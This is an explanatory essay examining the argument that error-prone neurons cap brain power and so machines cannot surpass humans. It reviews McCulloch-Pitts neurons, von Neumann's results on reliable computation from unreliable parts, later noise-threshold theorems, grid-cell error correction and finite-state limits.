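# Unreliable neurons and the limits of machine intelligence

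## The claim, its versions and the terms it uses

Neurons are the cells that carry signals through the brain. Since the 1940s, scientists have compared them with logic gates, the small switching circuits that make up a digital computer. But neurons are poor switches. A neuron may ignore a signal that set it off a moment earlier, and some neurons die every day and are not replaced. One argument based on these facts is that if the brain is a mass of crude, error-prone gates, its processing power must be limited, and so machines should never match or exceed human cognition.

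The question belongs partly to neuroscience and partly to the theory and engineering of computers. The answer depends on how closely a neuron resembles a logic gate, how much the errors of single neurons impair the brain as a whole, and whether a limit on brains would also apply to machines with a different design.

### Neurons and logic gates

A neuron has a cell body and two kinds of fibre that grow from it. Its dendrites form a branching tree that receives signals, and its axon, usually one longer fibre, sends them on. A synapse is the contact between the tip of an axon and another neuron, usually on a dendrite, with a microscopic gap between the two cells. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025). Fischler and Firschein write in *The Brain and the Computer*, a textbook chapter of the late 1980s, that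 a typical neuron interacts with between 1,000 and 10,000 cells.

When a neuron receives enough stimulation, it fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs the length of the axon. At the synapse, the spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which crosses the gap and attaches to receptors on the next cell. An excitatory synapse makes that cell more likely to fire, and an inhibitory synapse makes it less likely. Spikes are all-or-none, meaning that a neuron fires only if stimulation reaches a certain threshold, and stronger stimulation does not produce a bigger spike. A neuron can therefore convey the strength of a stimulus only by how often it fires, which Fischler and Firschein put at up to about 1,000 times a second.

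A logic gate turns one or more yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output by a fixed rule. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, an AND gate gives 1 only if all its inputs are 1, and an OR gate gives 1 if at least one input is 1. NOT reverses a single input, and NAND gives the opposite of AND. With only AND and NOT gates, an engineer can build a circuit for any rule that assigns a yes or a no to each combination of inputs.

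The all-or-none spike suggested that a neuron might be such a device. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) treated the firing of a neuron as a proposition that is either true or false at a given moment. Their model neuron fires if a fixed number of its excitatory synapses receive spikes within a window of less than a quarter of a millisecond, unless an inhibitory synapse receives even one spike. They also assumed that the only significant delay occurs at synapses and that the wiring never changes.

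The smallest example, as given in Rojas's *Neural Networks* (1996), has two excitatory inputs. Each has a weight of 1, so it adds 1 to the total when active. The unit fires if the total reaches the threshold, and the threshold determines which gate the unit is.

| Input A | Input B | Total | Output with threshold 2 (AND) | Output with threshold 1 (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
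| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A unit computes NOT if its threshold is 0 and its only input is inhibitory. It then fires unless that input is active. McCulloch and Pitts counted synapses and had no graded weights. Later authors gave each input its own weight, but this adds nothing in principle, since, as Rojas shows, an input with a weight of 2 has the same effect as two connections from one source. The term "threshold neuron" covers both the weighted and unweighted forms.

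McCulloch and Pitts went on to build nets of such units that reproduce psychological effects. For example, a cold object that touches the skin for an instant can feel hot, whereas one that stays there feels only cold. In their net, the neuron for "heat" fires if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier and was silent at the step after that. The neuron for "cold" fires if the cold receptor fired at both of the last two steps. They also remarked that a net of this sort, given a tape to read from and write on, can compute exactly the numbers that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can. So if the brain is literally a net of threshold neurons, a computer can work out whatever a brain can, given enough time and memory.

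McCulloch and Pitts's model of neurons as logic gates assumes fixed wiring, but real nets of neurons learn. They showed that a fixed, fictitious net with loops could behave like one that learns, but said plainly that they did not take this formal equivalence for a factual explanation. Four decades later, Fischler and Firschein reported that neurons were generally assumed to act as logic gates, and added that this was almost certainly too simple.

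### The argument in steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Neurons are logic gates.
2. These gates are unreliable.
3. So the brain's processing power is finite and low.
4. So machines cannot match or exceed human cognition.

This chain is a reconstruction. It joins claims that also occur separately, and puts them in the order that the conclusion needs.

*Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (1958), a survey of the mathematician John von Neumann's work, gives step 2 an exact meaning. The inputs of a reliable component determine its output, while those of an unreliable component determine only the probability of each output. For example, an unreliable component might give the NAND of its inputs with probability 1 − ε and the reverse with probability ε. If ε is 0.01, one output in a hundred is wrong. Cell death is a different kind of failure because a dead neuron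 never fires again. Fischler and Firschein put the loss at more than 1,000 neurons a day.

Neurons make errors because firing and transmission both depend on molecules that have to bind, unbind and diffuse, as Hsi-Ping Wang of the Salk Institute explained in Communications of the ACM around 2010. Wang thought nature could conceivably make more reliable neurons, but only by using more resources, which he held the brain cannot spare where slightly random results are good enough. If he is right, the unreliability saves resources, and the error rate of one neuron is a poor guide to what the whole brain can do.

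Step 3 combines two claims, that the brain's processing power is finite and that it is low. The first is true but trivial, because it follows from the size of the skull and the length of a life, and it would hold even if neurons never erred. The second is a claim about quantity, so it needs a number and something to compare it with, but steps 1 and 2 provide neither.

The largest gap is between steps 3 and 4, where the subject changes from brains to machines. Closing it would require another premise, such as that no machine can have more processing power than a brain, or that a machine can think only by copying a brain, including its faults. The conclusion would depend almost entirely on the added premise, and the unreliability of neurons supports neither of these.

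The first three steps support the opposite conclusion at least as well. If human cognition does run on crude parts with a low total output, then people who can make parts that almost never err don't have much to surpass, and reliable hardware will sooner or later overtake brains. This reasoning also has a gap, since it assumes that processing power is what machines lack, and a fast, reliable computer with the wrong program is no cleverer than a slow one. Still, the fact that the same premises can support both conclusions suggests that they do little to settle the matter. Neuroscientists mainly treat them as a puzzle. Communications of the ACM describes the field as trying to understand how a brain with fundamentally unreliable components can perform its tasks so reliably.

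### What people claim instead

The claims that people do put forward are looser than the four-step chain, and several of them contradict one of its steps.

One version of the claim is that unreliability grows with complexity, so that past some size, making a device bigger makes it worse. For example, if a device needs all of its 1,000 parts to work at once, and each part works 99.9 per cent of the time independently of the others, the device works about 37 per cent of the time. With 10,000 such parts, it works about once in 22,000 tries.

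Fischler and Firschein opened their chapter with three questions about the computer as an engine of intelligence: how well it serves as a model of the brain, whether there are problems that no logical device can solve, and whether there is a degree of complexity beyond which unreliability makes a physical device less competent instead of more. They asked the last question about both brains and machines. They came close to the opposite view, writing that simple things tend to fall into disorder, whereas a very complex system can have an organisation that keeps it going while its parts break down, as most living organisms do. Their table of the brain's physical attributes lists the reliability of the components as "low" and that of the system as "high", with a design life of more than 70 years.

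Von Neumann showed in 1952 that unreliable gates can compute reliably given enough redundancy, meaning more parts than the task strictly needs. But Fischler and Firschein did not think this explained the brain. They thought such schemes slow the effects of decay but provide no means of regeneration or improvement. They mentioned the suggestion that the brain is a tightly knit society of intelligent agents, which survives the loss of members as human societies do.

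Another claim is that a finite mind cannot build a greater one. The limit here comes from the designer, and the quality of the parts hardly matters. Von Neumann described the impression behind this claim, that artificial automata seem to show a builder must be more complicated than what it builds, but he added that living organisms suggest the opposite. Quotewise's *John von Neumann* page reproduces the passage without naming the work. His model of self-reproduction, summarised in the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, includes a constructor that can produce any automaton from a stored description. In an introduction to Ashby (1956), a cyberneticist's paper on amplifying intelligence, an editor says the hard part of intelligence is selecting the right answer from many candidates. Since a program can do the selecting, the editor sees no problem in a machine being more intelligent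 than its designer.

Many biologists object to the word "gate". Matthew Cobb, a historian of science at the University of Manchester, told Quanta Magazine that the McCulloch-Pitts framework was "complete rubbish" and that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all." His example was a maggot neuron that registers how far the body has stretched. It has 130 inputs and 200 outputs, and its signal varies by degree, with the neuron firing more the further the maggot stretches. Dendrites also seem to do some computing before a spike starts. If neurons do far more than gates, machines may be much further behind brains than a count of neurons suggests. But anyone who argues this way has given up step 1, and cannot also rely on the crudeness of neurons to show that the brain's power is low.

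The claim that brains are already close to physical limits conflicts with step 3. If evolution has brought the brain near the maximum physics allows for its size and energy supply, then its processing power is far from low, and machines would have little room to surpass it.

The last version of the claim is that superhuman machines would need too much energy to be practical. It rests on a comparison with the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, roughly twice the power of an LED bulb. Srikanth Ramaswamy, who heads a neural circuits laboratory at Newcastle University, told Quanta Magazine that no artificial neural network could ever do the same. Leo Kozachkov, a computational neuroscientist whom the magazine also interviewed, doubted that the comparison is fair as it stands, because nobody has settled whether the brain's energy use should include a lifetime of learning or hundreds of millions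 of years of evolution. High electricity bills would affect how many such machines people could afford to run, but an inefficient machine could still be more intelligent than a person.

### Limits on brains, on copies of brains and on machines

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "limit", which can refer to three different things.

A limit on brains is a bound on what a nervous system made of neurons could do. Two examples are the top firing rate of about 1,000 spikes a second and the number of neurons that fit into a skull.

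A limit on copies of brains is a bound on what a machine could do by reproducing how the brain works. Such a machine would share some of the brain's limits but not others. A faithful simulation of a person's neurons would presumably make the same arithmetic mistakes as that person, but on fast enough hardware it could do the arithmetic in a thousandth of the time.

A limit on machines in general applies to any system that people could build. The best-known example for computers is Alan Turing's result that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Better components cannot remove this limit, and it shows that machines fall short of people only if people can do what no program can.

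Steps 1 to 3 of the argument, if sound, would establish a limit on brains, but step 4 asserts a limit on machines in general. The biologists' objection about gates implies that the brain is harder to copy, but it does not apply to other designs. In Quanta Magazine, Thomas Naselaris of the University of Minnesota described current AI as finding new routes to intelligence without trying to re-create human biology.

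Fischler and Firschein supply a homely case of a limit that holds for one design and fails for another. A machine that sorts *n* numbers by comparing them two at a time needs a number of comparisons that grows in proportion to *n* log *n*, and mathematicians have proved that no cleverer program of that type can do better. Now cut *n* pieces of dry spaghetti, each as long as one of the numbers. Hold them loosely in one hand, knock the bundle on a table so that the lower ends line up, and pull out the tallest piece, then the next tallest, until none remain. The work grows only in proportion to *n*. The proof was correct, but its subject was machines that compare numbers in pairs, and the spaghetti is not one of them. (The trick has its own bounds: Fischler and Firschein knew of no analog device that fully solves the problems that are hardest for ordinary computers.)

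A conclusion about what a computer can or cannot do comes from an abstract model, and it holds for a physical system only when we view the system in terms of that model. The threshold neuron is one such model. Even a strict proof that there are limits to what nets of unreliable threshold neurons can do would apply to a brain only to the extent that its neurons behave like threshold neurons, and to a computer chip only to the extent that its circuits fail in the way the proof assumes.

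## Theorems on reliable computation with unreliable parts

The main mathematical result about gates that make random errors is that a machine made entirely of them can reach any accuracy its designer wants, if each gate errs rarely enough. This property, called fault tolerance, goes further than ordinary error correction because the gates that find and repair the errors also err. Above a certain error rate per gate, called the noise threshold, adding more gates does not help.

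The first proof that unreliable parts can compute reliably comes from lectures that von Neumann gave at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952 and published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952). He first showed how errors accumulate if nothing corrects them. Suppose a unit stores one bit by feeding its output back into its input, and flips the bit with probability *e* in each cycle. After *s* cycles, the bit is right with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2*e*)^*s*. If *e* is 0.01, that probability is 91 per cent after 10 cycles, 57 per cent after 100, and almost exactly 50 per cent after 1,000, which is no better than chance. Von Neumann considered a wrong answer less of a danger in a long computation than an irrelevant one, which has lost all connection with the question.

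### Voting when the voter also errs

The simplest remedy is to run three copies of a machine and take the majority's answer. If each copy is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that two or three are wrong is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. For *p* = 0.05, this is 0.00725, about a seventh of one copy's error rate.

But the gate that counts the votes also errs, with probability *e*. The result is wrong if the majority is wrong and the voter works, or if the majority is right and the voter fails. Together these come to

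new error = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)(3*p*² − 2*p*³).

The designer can now triple the whole arrangement, voter included, and vote again. Whether this helps depends on the voter.

| Rounds of voting | Error if *e* = 0.01 | Error if *e* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.0171 | 0.204 |
| 2 | 0.0109 | 0.265 |
| 3 | 0.0103 | 0.304 |
| 5 | 0.0103 | 0.355 |
| 10 | 0.0103 | 0.422 |

With the better voter, the error falls to slightly more than the voter's own error rate and stays there. The worse voter adds more error than it removes in every round, so the error rises towards 0.5.

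The boundary between the two cases can be found from answers that are barely better than chance. Their error is 0.5 − *d*, where *d* is a small edge. A perfect majority vote increases that edge to 1.5*d*, and the voter's own errors then multiply it by 1 − 2*e*. The edge grows if 1.5(1 − 2*e*) is more than 1, so *e* must be below 1/6, or about 16.7 per cent. Von Neumann reached the same figure by solving for the error levels that a round of voting leaves unchanged. One of them is always 0.5, and there are others only if *e* is below 1/6. A voter just under the threshold is still of little use, since at *e* = 0.16 the error settles at 0.38.

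Computing an answer reliably is harder than preserving one by voting. When a gate combines lines that carry different messages, there is no majority to take, and the error can rise to as much as *e* + 3*p*. Von Neumann therefore alternated steps of computing with steps of voting, and showed that the error stays under control if *e* is below 0.0073. This design has two serious faults. The final answer comes out of a single gate, so it cannot be more reliable than that gate. Each step of computing also triples the number of parts. For 160 successive steps, which von Neumann did not think excessive for an ordinary calculation, the number of parts grows by a factor of about 2 × 10^76, more than his figure for the number of electrons in the universe.

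### Bundles of lines

His second design, multiplexing, replaces each line with a bundle of *N* lines that all carry the same message. The bundle means "yes" if at least 93 per cent of its lines are active and "no" if at most 7 per cent are. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. These levels gave the best results in his calculations.

Three ranks of *N* NAND gates replace each single NAND gate. In the first rank, every gate takes one line from each of the two input bundles. Suppose that both bundles mean "yes", that 5 per cent of the lines in each are wrongly silent, and that a gate errs once in 200 operations. The output should be "no", but a gate fires wrongly if either of its two lines is silent. About 10 per cent of the output lines are therefore wrong, which is double the input error and outside the permitted range.

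The other two ranks form what von Neumann called the restoring organ. It splits every line in two, shuffles the branches and feeds them in pairs to the second rank. A gate there gives a wrong output only if both of its inputs are wrong or the gate itself fails, which happens to about 1.5 per cent of them. The shuffling matters because the two branches of a line carry the same error, so a gate that received both could not correct it. A NAND gate also inverts the message, so a third rank has to invert it again, which raises the error to about 3.5 per cent. That is less than the 5 per cent at the start, so the machine can repeat the cycle indefinitely.

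This design requires a gate error below 0.0107. The chance of a malfunction then falls very steeply as the bundles grow, whereas with a higher gate error it never falls below a certain level, however thick the bundles. Von Neumann gave figures for a gate error of 0.005.

| Lines per bundle | Chance of malfunction per operation |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10^-2 |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10^-6 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10^-10 |
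| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10^-19 |
| 25,000 | 1.2 × 10^-23 |

Michael Godfrey of Stanford University, who edited the lectures in 2010, recalculated the figures and found chances up to about five times higher. This makes little practical difference, since adding 3 or 4 per cent more lines offsets the increase.

Von Neumann wanted a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each working once every five microseconds, to make no more than one error in eight hours. That takes bundles of about 14,000 lines. He considered bundles of this size impractical with the technology of the time, but not unreasonable for parts as small as neurons.

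### An estimate for the brain

Von Neumann next worked out how thick the bundles would need to be in a human brain. He raised the usual figure of 10^10 neurons to 10^13 "organs" to allow for synapses and other parts that may act as separate units. He guessed that each organ operates an average of 10 times a second. Because people do not ordinarily observe serious errors of the whole system, he allowed one in 10,000 years. In that time the organs would operate about 3.2 × 10^25 times, so the chance of a malfunction per operation would have to be about 3 × 10^-26. With a gate error of 0.005, each bundle would need about 28,000 lines.

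He then corrected the figure. If 28,000 organs do the work of one, there are 28,000 times fewer operations that matter, and the permitted chance of a malfunction rises to 9 × 10^-22. Bundles of 23,000 lines are then enough. Allowing a serious error every six months instead of every 10,000 years only lowers this to 19,000. The result therefore depends much less on his guesses about the brain's size, speed and record of errors than on the gate error, which he assumed.

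A brain can be reliable even if its parts are not, but the redundancy this requires uses up most of the parts. Each bundle of 23,000 lines needs three ranks of gates, so by this estimate 10^13 organs would do the work of only about 145 million perfect ones. If the brain were a multiplexed machine of this kind, it would lose most of its processing power to the unreliability of its neurons.

Von Neumann doubted that his scheme was a model of the nervous system. He thought it followed a plan taken from mathematical logic too rigidly, whereas the nervous system seems more flexible. Nerve signals appear to convey quantities by the frequency of their spikes, and chemical processes alternate with electrical ones. He did see some similarities, since nerves are bundles of fibres and some pools of neurons might restore signals. But he warned that it is dangerous to equate the real world with the models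 people build to explain it.

Warren McCulloch, who co-developed the threshold neuron model, took up the problem at von Neumann's request. In the early 1960s, he recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann had been unhappy with his own findings because they required better neurons than he could expect in real brains, and far too many of them.

McCulloch thought three of von Neumann's choices had made the problem look worse than it was. One was to build everything from a single logical function, which discards the redundancy that logic already has. For example, if A is true exactly when B is, a faulty gate that outputs only "A implies B" still gives a true result, which may be enough for the next step. Another was to treat every error as if it appeared on the axon regardless of the input. A neuron whose threshold shifts slightly gives the wrong output for only some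 input patterns, and a good design can ensure that those patterns don't matter. McCulloch's collaborators Manuel Blum and Eugene Prange studied nets in which 40 neurons, each with 40 inputs, feed one output neuron. For 85 per cent of the input patterns, it made no difference whether a given neuron fired.

Most of von Neumann's 28,000-fold redundancy came from his choice to give each neuron only two inputs. With a gate error rate of 1 in 200, he needed three ranks of 5,000 neurons to limit malfunctions to about one in a million operations. Leo Verbeek, another collaborator, let every neuron receive all the lines of each bundle and reached the same reliability with 10 neurons per rank. This comparison assumes that a neuron with many inputs errs no more often than one with two, which may not be true of real cells.

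McCulloch was dissatisfied even with this form of repetition, because the work done per neuron tends to zero as the required reliability rises. He preferred a method by Jack Cowan and Shmuel Winograd, which adapts the coding used to send messages over noisy telephone lines. Each rank of neurons decodes what it receives, computes, and encodes the result for the next rank. The computation is spread so widely that no neuron has a fixed job, and McCulloch compared asking what one neuron does to asking what the function of the third letter of English words is. The method requires more connections.

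### Exact thresholds and the cost in parts

Von Neumann's limits of 0.0073 and 0.0107 apply only to his particular designs. Later researchers looked for the highest gate error that any design can tolerate. They mostly studied formulas, which are circuits where each gate sends its output to only one other gate. In these theorems, a reliable formula only has to be right with a probability that exceeds one half by some fixed margin, however large the formula.

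Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller showed in 1991 that the exact threshold for gates with three inputs is 1/6, the same as for simple majority voting. For two inputs, William Evans and Nicholas Pippenger showed in 1998 that formulas of NAND gates work up to an error of (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9 per cent. In *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007), Unger proved that no other choice of two-input gates does better and conjectured that the same limit holds for circuits in general.

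His proof shows why noise above the threshold limits what a formula can compute. Each gate's noise weakens, on average, the signal's dependence on any given input, so this dependence shrinks exponentially with the number of gates the signal passes through. In a formula with many inputs, some must be far from the output, and these have almost no influence on it. A formula with noise above the threshold can therefore compute only functions that depend on a limited number of inputs. This limit applies to any machine that fits the assumptions, whether or not it resembles a brain.

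The limit is less severe for gates with more inputs. Evans and Leonard Schulman found the exact threshold for formulas built from gates with *k* inputs, for any odd *k*. Their expression, which Unger reproduces, gives the following values.

| Inputs per gate | Highest tolerable gate error |
|---|---|
| 2 (Unger) | 8.9% |
| 3 | 16.7% |
| 5 | 23.3% |
| 11 | 31.5% |
| 101 | 43.8% |
| 1,001 | 48.0% |

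A gate that errs 50 per cent of the time is useless, but with a thousand inputs, roughly the low end of the range for a typical neuron, almost any lower error rate allows reliable computation. The table supports McCulloch's complaint about two-input neurons. However, it assumes a single error rate for the thousand-input gate, whereas a neuron has a separate chance of error at each synapse.

Adding signal values can also make computation more reliable. Tan, Ho and Chuang (2023), in *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise*, studied gates whose lines carry three values instead of two. The values stand for yes, no and "an error has occurred". With this third value, two-input gates can compute reliably up to an error rate of 1/6, almost twice the limit for two-input gates with only two values.

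Von Neumann argued that the number of gates has to grow only by a factor proportional to log(*N*/δ), where *N* is now the number of gates in the error-free design and δ is the permitted chance of a wrong result. Roland Dobrushin and Sergei Ortyukov later proved this, according to Tan and colleagues. If δ is one in a million, going from a million gates to a billion increases the redundancy per gate by only a quarter. A fault-tolerant machine can therefore grow without limit while its redundancy per gate rises slowly, which answers the claim that past some size a bigger machine must be less competent. Fault tolerance also makes the machine slower because, according to *Noisy Random Boolean Formulae* (2010), the restoring gates make a formula deeper and a signal takes longer to pass through it.

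### Neurons with graded noise

All these theorems concern gates that output yes or no and are sometimes wrong. A neuron that conveys a quantity by how often it fires can also be slightly off, because random variation raises or lowers its firing rate.

Repetition does much less against this kind of noise. Averaging *N* noisy copies reduces the noise only by a factor of the square root of *N*, so making it 10 times smaller takes 100 times as many neurons. With yes-or-no errors, by contrast, adding a fixed number of copies makes a wrong majority 10 times less likely, and adding the same number again makes it 100 times less likely. Von Neumann had noticed the problem with averaging. He calculated that in a bundle of 20,000 lines whose level of activity represents a number, each operation adds an error of about 1 per cent, so little of the original number is left after a moderate number of operations.

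Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*, looked for a way around this in the brain. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a region of the mammalian brain. As a rat moves, each grid cell fires at regularly spaced spots that form a lattice, and the spacing differs between groups of cells. Because the lattice repeats, one group shows only where the rat is within the repeating pattern, as a clock shows the hour but not the day. Several groups with different spacings together identify the place.

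An example with whole numbers shows how such a code corrects errors. Let the spacings be 3, 5 and 7, and record a position by its remainders after division by each. Position 8 becomes (2, 3, 1). There are 105 possible combinations, but if the animal needs only positions 0 to 9, just ten of them are valid. If noise turns (2, 3, 1) into (2, 3, 4), the decoder can detect the error because no position from 0 to 9 has these remainders. It can then recover position 8, the only valid position that matches two of the three.

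With real, graded signals, the decoder compares each candidate position with the signal from each group of cells and adds a score ranging from 1 for a good match to −1 for a complete mismatch. The true position's total grows in proportion to the number of groups. A false position's matches and mismatches cancel on average, so its total typically differs from zero by an amount proportional only to the square root of that number. If noise reduces the average match for the true position to 0.5, then with 10 groups the true position scores about 5, and the false ones typically differ from zero by about 2. With 100 groups, the true position scores about 50, and the false ones typically differ from zero by about 7. The chance that a false position outscores the true one therefore falls exponentially as groups are added, which averaging cannot achieve.

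To compute with this code rather than just store a number, Zlokapa and colleagues extended it beyond anything that biologists have observed. For an AND gate, the network adds the codes of two inputs, each of which stands for either 0 or a fixed number *a*. The decoder finds whether the sum is 0, *a* or 2*a*, and a last layer writes the code for "yes" only if it is 2*a*. All the neurons in the decoder and encoder are noisy too. The network can simulate any formula of yes-or-no gates to any accuracy if its neurons' noise is below a threshold. The number of neurons grows in proportion to *N* log(*N*/δ), much as with noisy gates.

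The grid code does not reliably correct for synapses that fail to transmit. Zlokapa and colleagues also tried a version of von Neumann's repeated tripling that takes the median of three signals, but it tolerates a failure rate of only 3.72 per cent, far below the roughly 50 per cent they took from recordings of real synapses. Their main design instead builds NAND gates from grid-coded neurons and uses them in Evans and Pippenger's construction, which works if each gate fails less than about 9 per cent of the time.

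Zlokapa and colleagues then compared this design with biology. Animals have only about 10 lattice spacings, too few to tolerate much noise. But the brain repeats each lattice an estimated 1,000 to 10,000 times, so they simulated 10 spacings with 3,000 copies each. This network withstood synaptic failure rates up to about 0.7 and noise with a standard deviation up to about 1.4, on a scale where a neuron's output averages 0.5. They put both values at about 0.5 in real neurons, meaning that half the signals fail to cross the synapse and the noise is as large as the average output. Real neurons would therefore be reliable enough for fault-tolerant computing.

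The result is weaker evidence about the brain than it may seem. A single coded number takes 30,000 neurons, about as many as there are lines in one of von Neumann's bundles. The network needs carefully chosen connection strengths, and it compensates for failed synapses by a factor that depends on the failure rate, which must be known in advance. It also avoids the square-root law only because the coded values come from a fixed list, which lets the decoder round a noisy value to the nearest entry. Zlokapa and colleagues write that, without experimental verification, it remains uncertain whether the brain performs fault-tolerant computation. But their threshold is only a lower bound, and a better design might tolerate more noise with fewer neurons.

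### Errors that occur together

Nearly all of these results assume that gates or neurons err independently. Von Neumann called his version of this assumption "unrealistic" but did not attempt the harder calculation without it. A neuron's chance of error may depend on its inputs, its recent history and its surroundings, and may differ from one neuron to the next.

Unequal error rates seem to be the lesser problem. A theorem in *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity* (2018) covers formulas built from AND gates and XOR gates with different error rates. An XOR gate gives "yes" if exactly one of its two inputs is active. If the AND gates err more than 1/6 of the time, reliable computing is impossible, even if the XOR gates are almost perfect. There is still a threshold, but it applies to the AND gates alone, so an average error rate over all the parts could be misleading.

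Shared errors are much more damaging than independent ones. If once in a million operations some disturbance upsets all the lines of a bundle together, the bundle fails at least that often, whether it has 5,000 lines or 5 million. Even weak correlations between errors matter when there are many copies. If the noise in any two of 3,000 neurons has a correlation of only 0.01, their average is no more precise than that of 97 independent neurons. In the simulations by Zlokapa and colleagues, the tolerable noise grows with the square root of the number of copies. By that rule, a correlation of 0.01 among the copies of each lattice would cut the tolerable noise from 1.4 to about 0.25, below their biological value of 0.5. This rough estimate suggests that their conclusion could fail if neurons share even a little noise.

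A net can still compute correctly despite some errors that all its neurons share. Von Neumann had asked how people can think and speak correctly after drinking enough absinthe to alter the threshold of every neuron. In *Three of von Neumann's Biological Questions*, McCulloch, Gesteland and colleagues answered with small nets that they called logically stable. When all the thresholds in such a net of three neurons rise or fall together, each neuron computes a different function, but the changes cancel and the net still computes the same one. McCulloch and colleagues conceded, however, that adding further ranks of these nets does not improve reliability if neurons fire or fail at random regardless of their input, as in von Neumann's model.

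The theorems also cover temporary errors but not cell death. In a multiplexed brain, each dead neuron would use up part of the 7 per cent of lines that are allowed to be wrong. At 1,000 deaths a day, the brain would lose about 0.03 per cent of its neurons in 70 years. Even a hundred times as many deaths would come to only 3 per cent, so the losses would be a small burden if they were evenly spread. Faulty wiring may be a larger burden. Neuroanatomists whom McCulloch asked guessed that between 2 and 10 per cent of axons go completely astray, which could use up the whole margin by itself.

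Much of the brain's work may need no such protection. Von Neumann estimated that a signal may cross only about 10 synapses from the sense organs through the brain to the muscles. If each step had a 1 per cent error rate and nothing corrected the errors, a yes-or-no message would still arrive correctly 91 per cent of the time, which may be good enough for many purposes. Signals that circulate in loops pass through many more steps. A person doing a long sum in their head depends on such loops, so something must keep restoring the signals in them, whether or not it works like multiplexing or a grid code.

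## Arguments about whether a finite, noisy brain can be imitated or surpassed

The theorems on fault tolerance concern what unreliable parts can do together and don't show whether a different machine could do what a brain does. The four-step argument is that no machine can match the brain because the brain's power is finite. But finiteness supports the opposite conclusion, since a digital machine can in principle imitate any finite system.

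### Why finiteness helps the imitator

If a system has a finite number of states that affect what it does next, a table can describe its behaviour completely by listing the output and next state for every combination of state and input. Computer scientists call such a system a finite automaton. A digital machine with enough memory for the table can reproduce the behaviour by looking up one line per step. Stephen Kleene and Marvin Minsky proved that nets of McCulloch-Pitts neurons have the same computational power as finite automata, as recounted in *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (Cabessa and Strozecki, 2023).

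If the system behaves partly at random, each line of the table lists several possible next states with their probabilities, and the machine draws a random number to choose one. It will make each choice as often as the original does, though not always at the same times.

The table is useful for the proof but far too large to build. A net of only 300 yes-or-no neurons has 2^300 states, or about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But a program that knows the wiring needs only 300 bits to record the current state, and it can compute the next state one neuron at a time. The size of an imitation therefore depends on how compactly the rules can be described.

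Physics limits the number of states a brain can have, even though its voltages and chemical concentrations seem to vary continuously. According to a bound that the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived in 1981, a sphere of radius *R* with total energy *E* can hold at most 2π*RE*/(ħ*c* ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and *c* is the speed of light. For a brain of 1.5 kilograms in a sphere of radius 6.7 centimetres, the limit is about 2.6 × 10^42 bits.

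The Bekenstein bound has no practical use for imitating a brain. It includes every bit that the brain's whole mass could encode if converted to energy, and only a black hole reaches it. Storing 100 bits for each of 10,000 synapses on each of 86 billion neurons would take about 9 × 10^16 bits, which is about 3 × 10^25 times smaller than the bound. The bound also applies equally to a computer of the same size and mass, so it supports neither side of the argument.

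*A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) describes a more informative limit, which researchers have proved for several kinds of noisy system and propose as a general postulate. However long it runs, a physical system with *s* bits of memory can solve only problems that a digital computer could solve with memory limited to some fixed power of *s*, such as *s*² or *s*³. A computer imitating the system may need far more memory than the system has, but far less than the full table would require. It may still need a very long time.

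A finite system can also be surpassed in a strict sense. Suppose a device with *n* states reads a row of identical marks. There are *n* + 1 possible rows of 0 to *n* marks, so at least two of them must leave the device in the same state. The device cannot distinguish those two rows afterwards, but one with more states can. Counting marks is not intelligence, but the example shows that being finite does not in itself make a system unsurpassable.

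### Infinite precision and noise

The finite-state argument would fail for a brain that used continuous quantities with unlimited precision. In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied neural networks whose neurons can output any value between 0 and 1. Such a network can compute whatever a Turing machine can if its weights are fractions, and more if its weights can be any real numbers, which may have infinitely many digits.

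A single weight can store an infinite table in its digits. In this table, the *k*th bit is 1 if the *k*th program in a numbered list of all possible programs eventually stops, and 0 if it runs forever. By Turing's result on stopping, no program can calculate this sequence, but a real number can still have it as its digits. Cabessa and Strozecki write each bit as a digit in base 4, with 3 for 1 and 1 for 0, so that the bits 1, 0, 1 become 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64, or about 0.859. A number whose first bit is 0 is at most 0.5, and one whose first bit is 1 is at least 0.75, so a neuron can easily distinguish the two cases. The net then multiplies the number by 4, subtracts the digit it has just read, and reads the next one.

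All the extra power comes from information that someone has put into the weight. Cabessa and Strozecki measure this information by the length of the shortest program that prints the weight's digits, and show that the net's power rises with it. A weight of π/4 would add nothing, because a short program can print its digits. Random choices can also carry information if the digits of their probability encode it. The net can recover those digits by counting outcomes, but each additional binary digit takes about four times as many trials.

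Noise ruins the trick because each reading multiplies any error in the weight by 4. After ten readings, an error of one in a million grows to about 1, the whole range of the signal, so only about nine entries of the infinite table can be read reliably.

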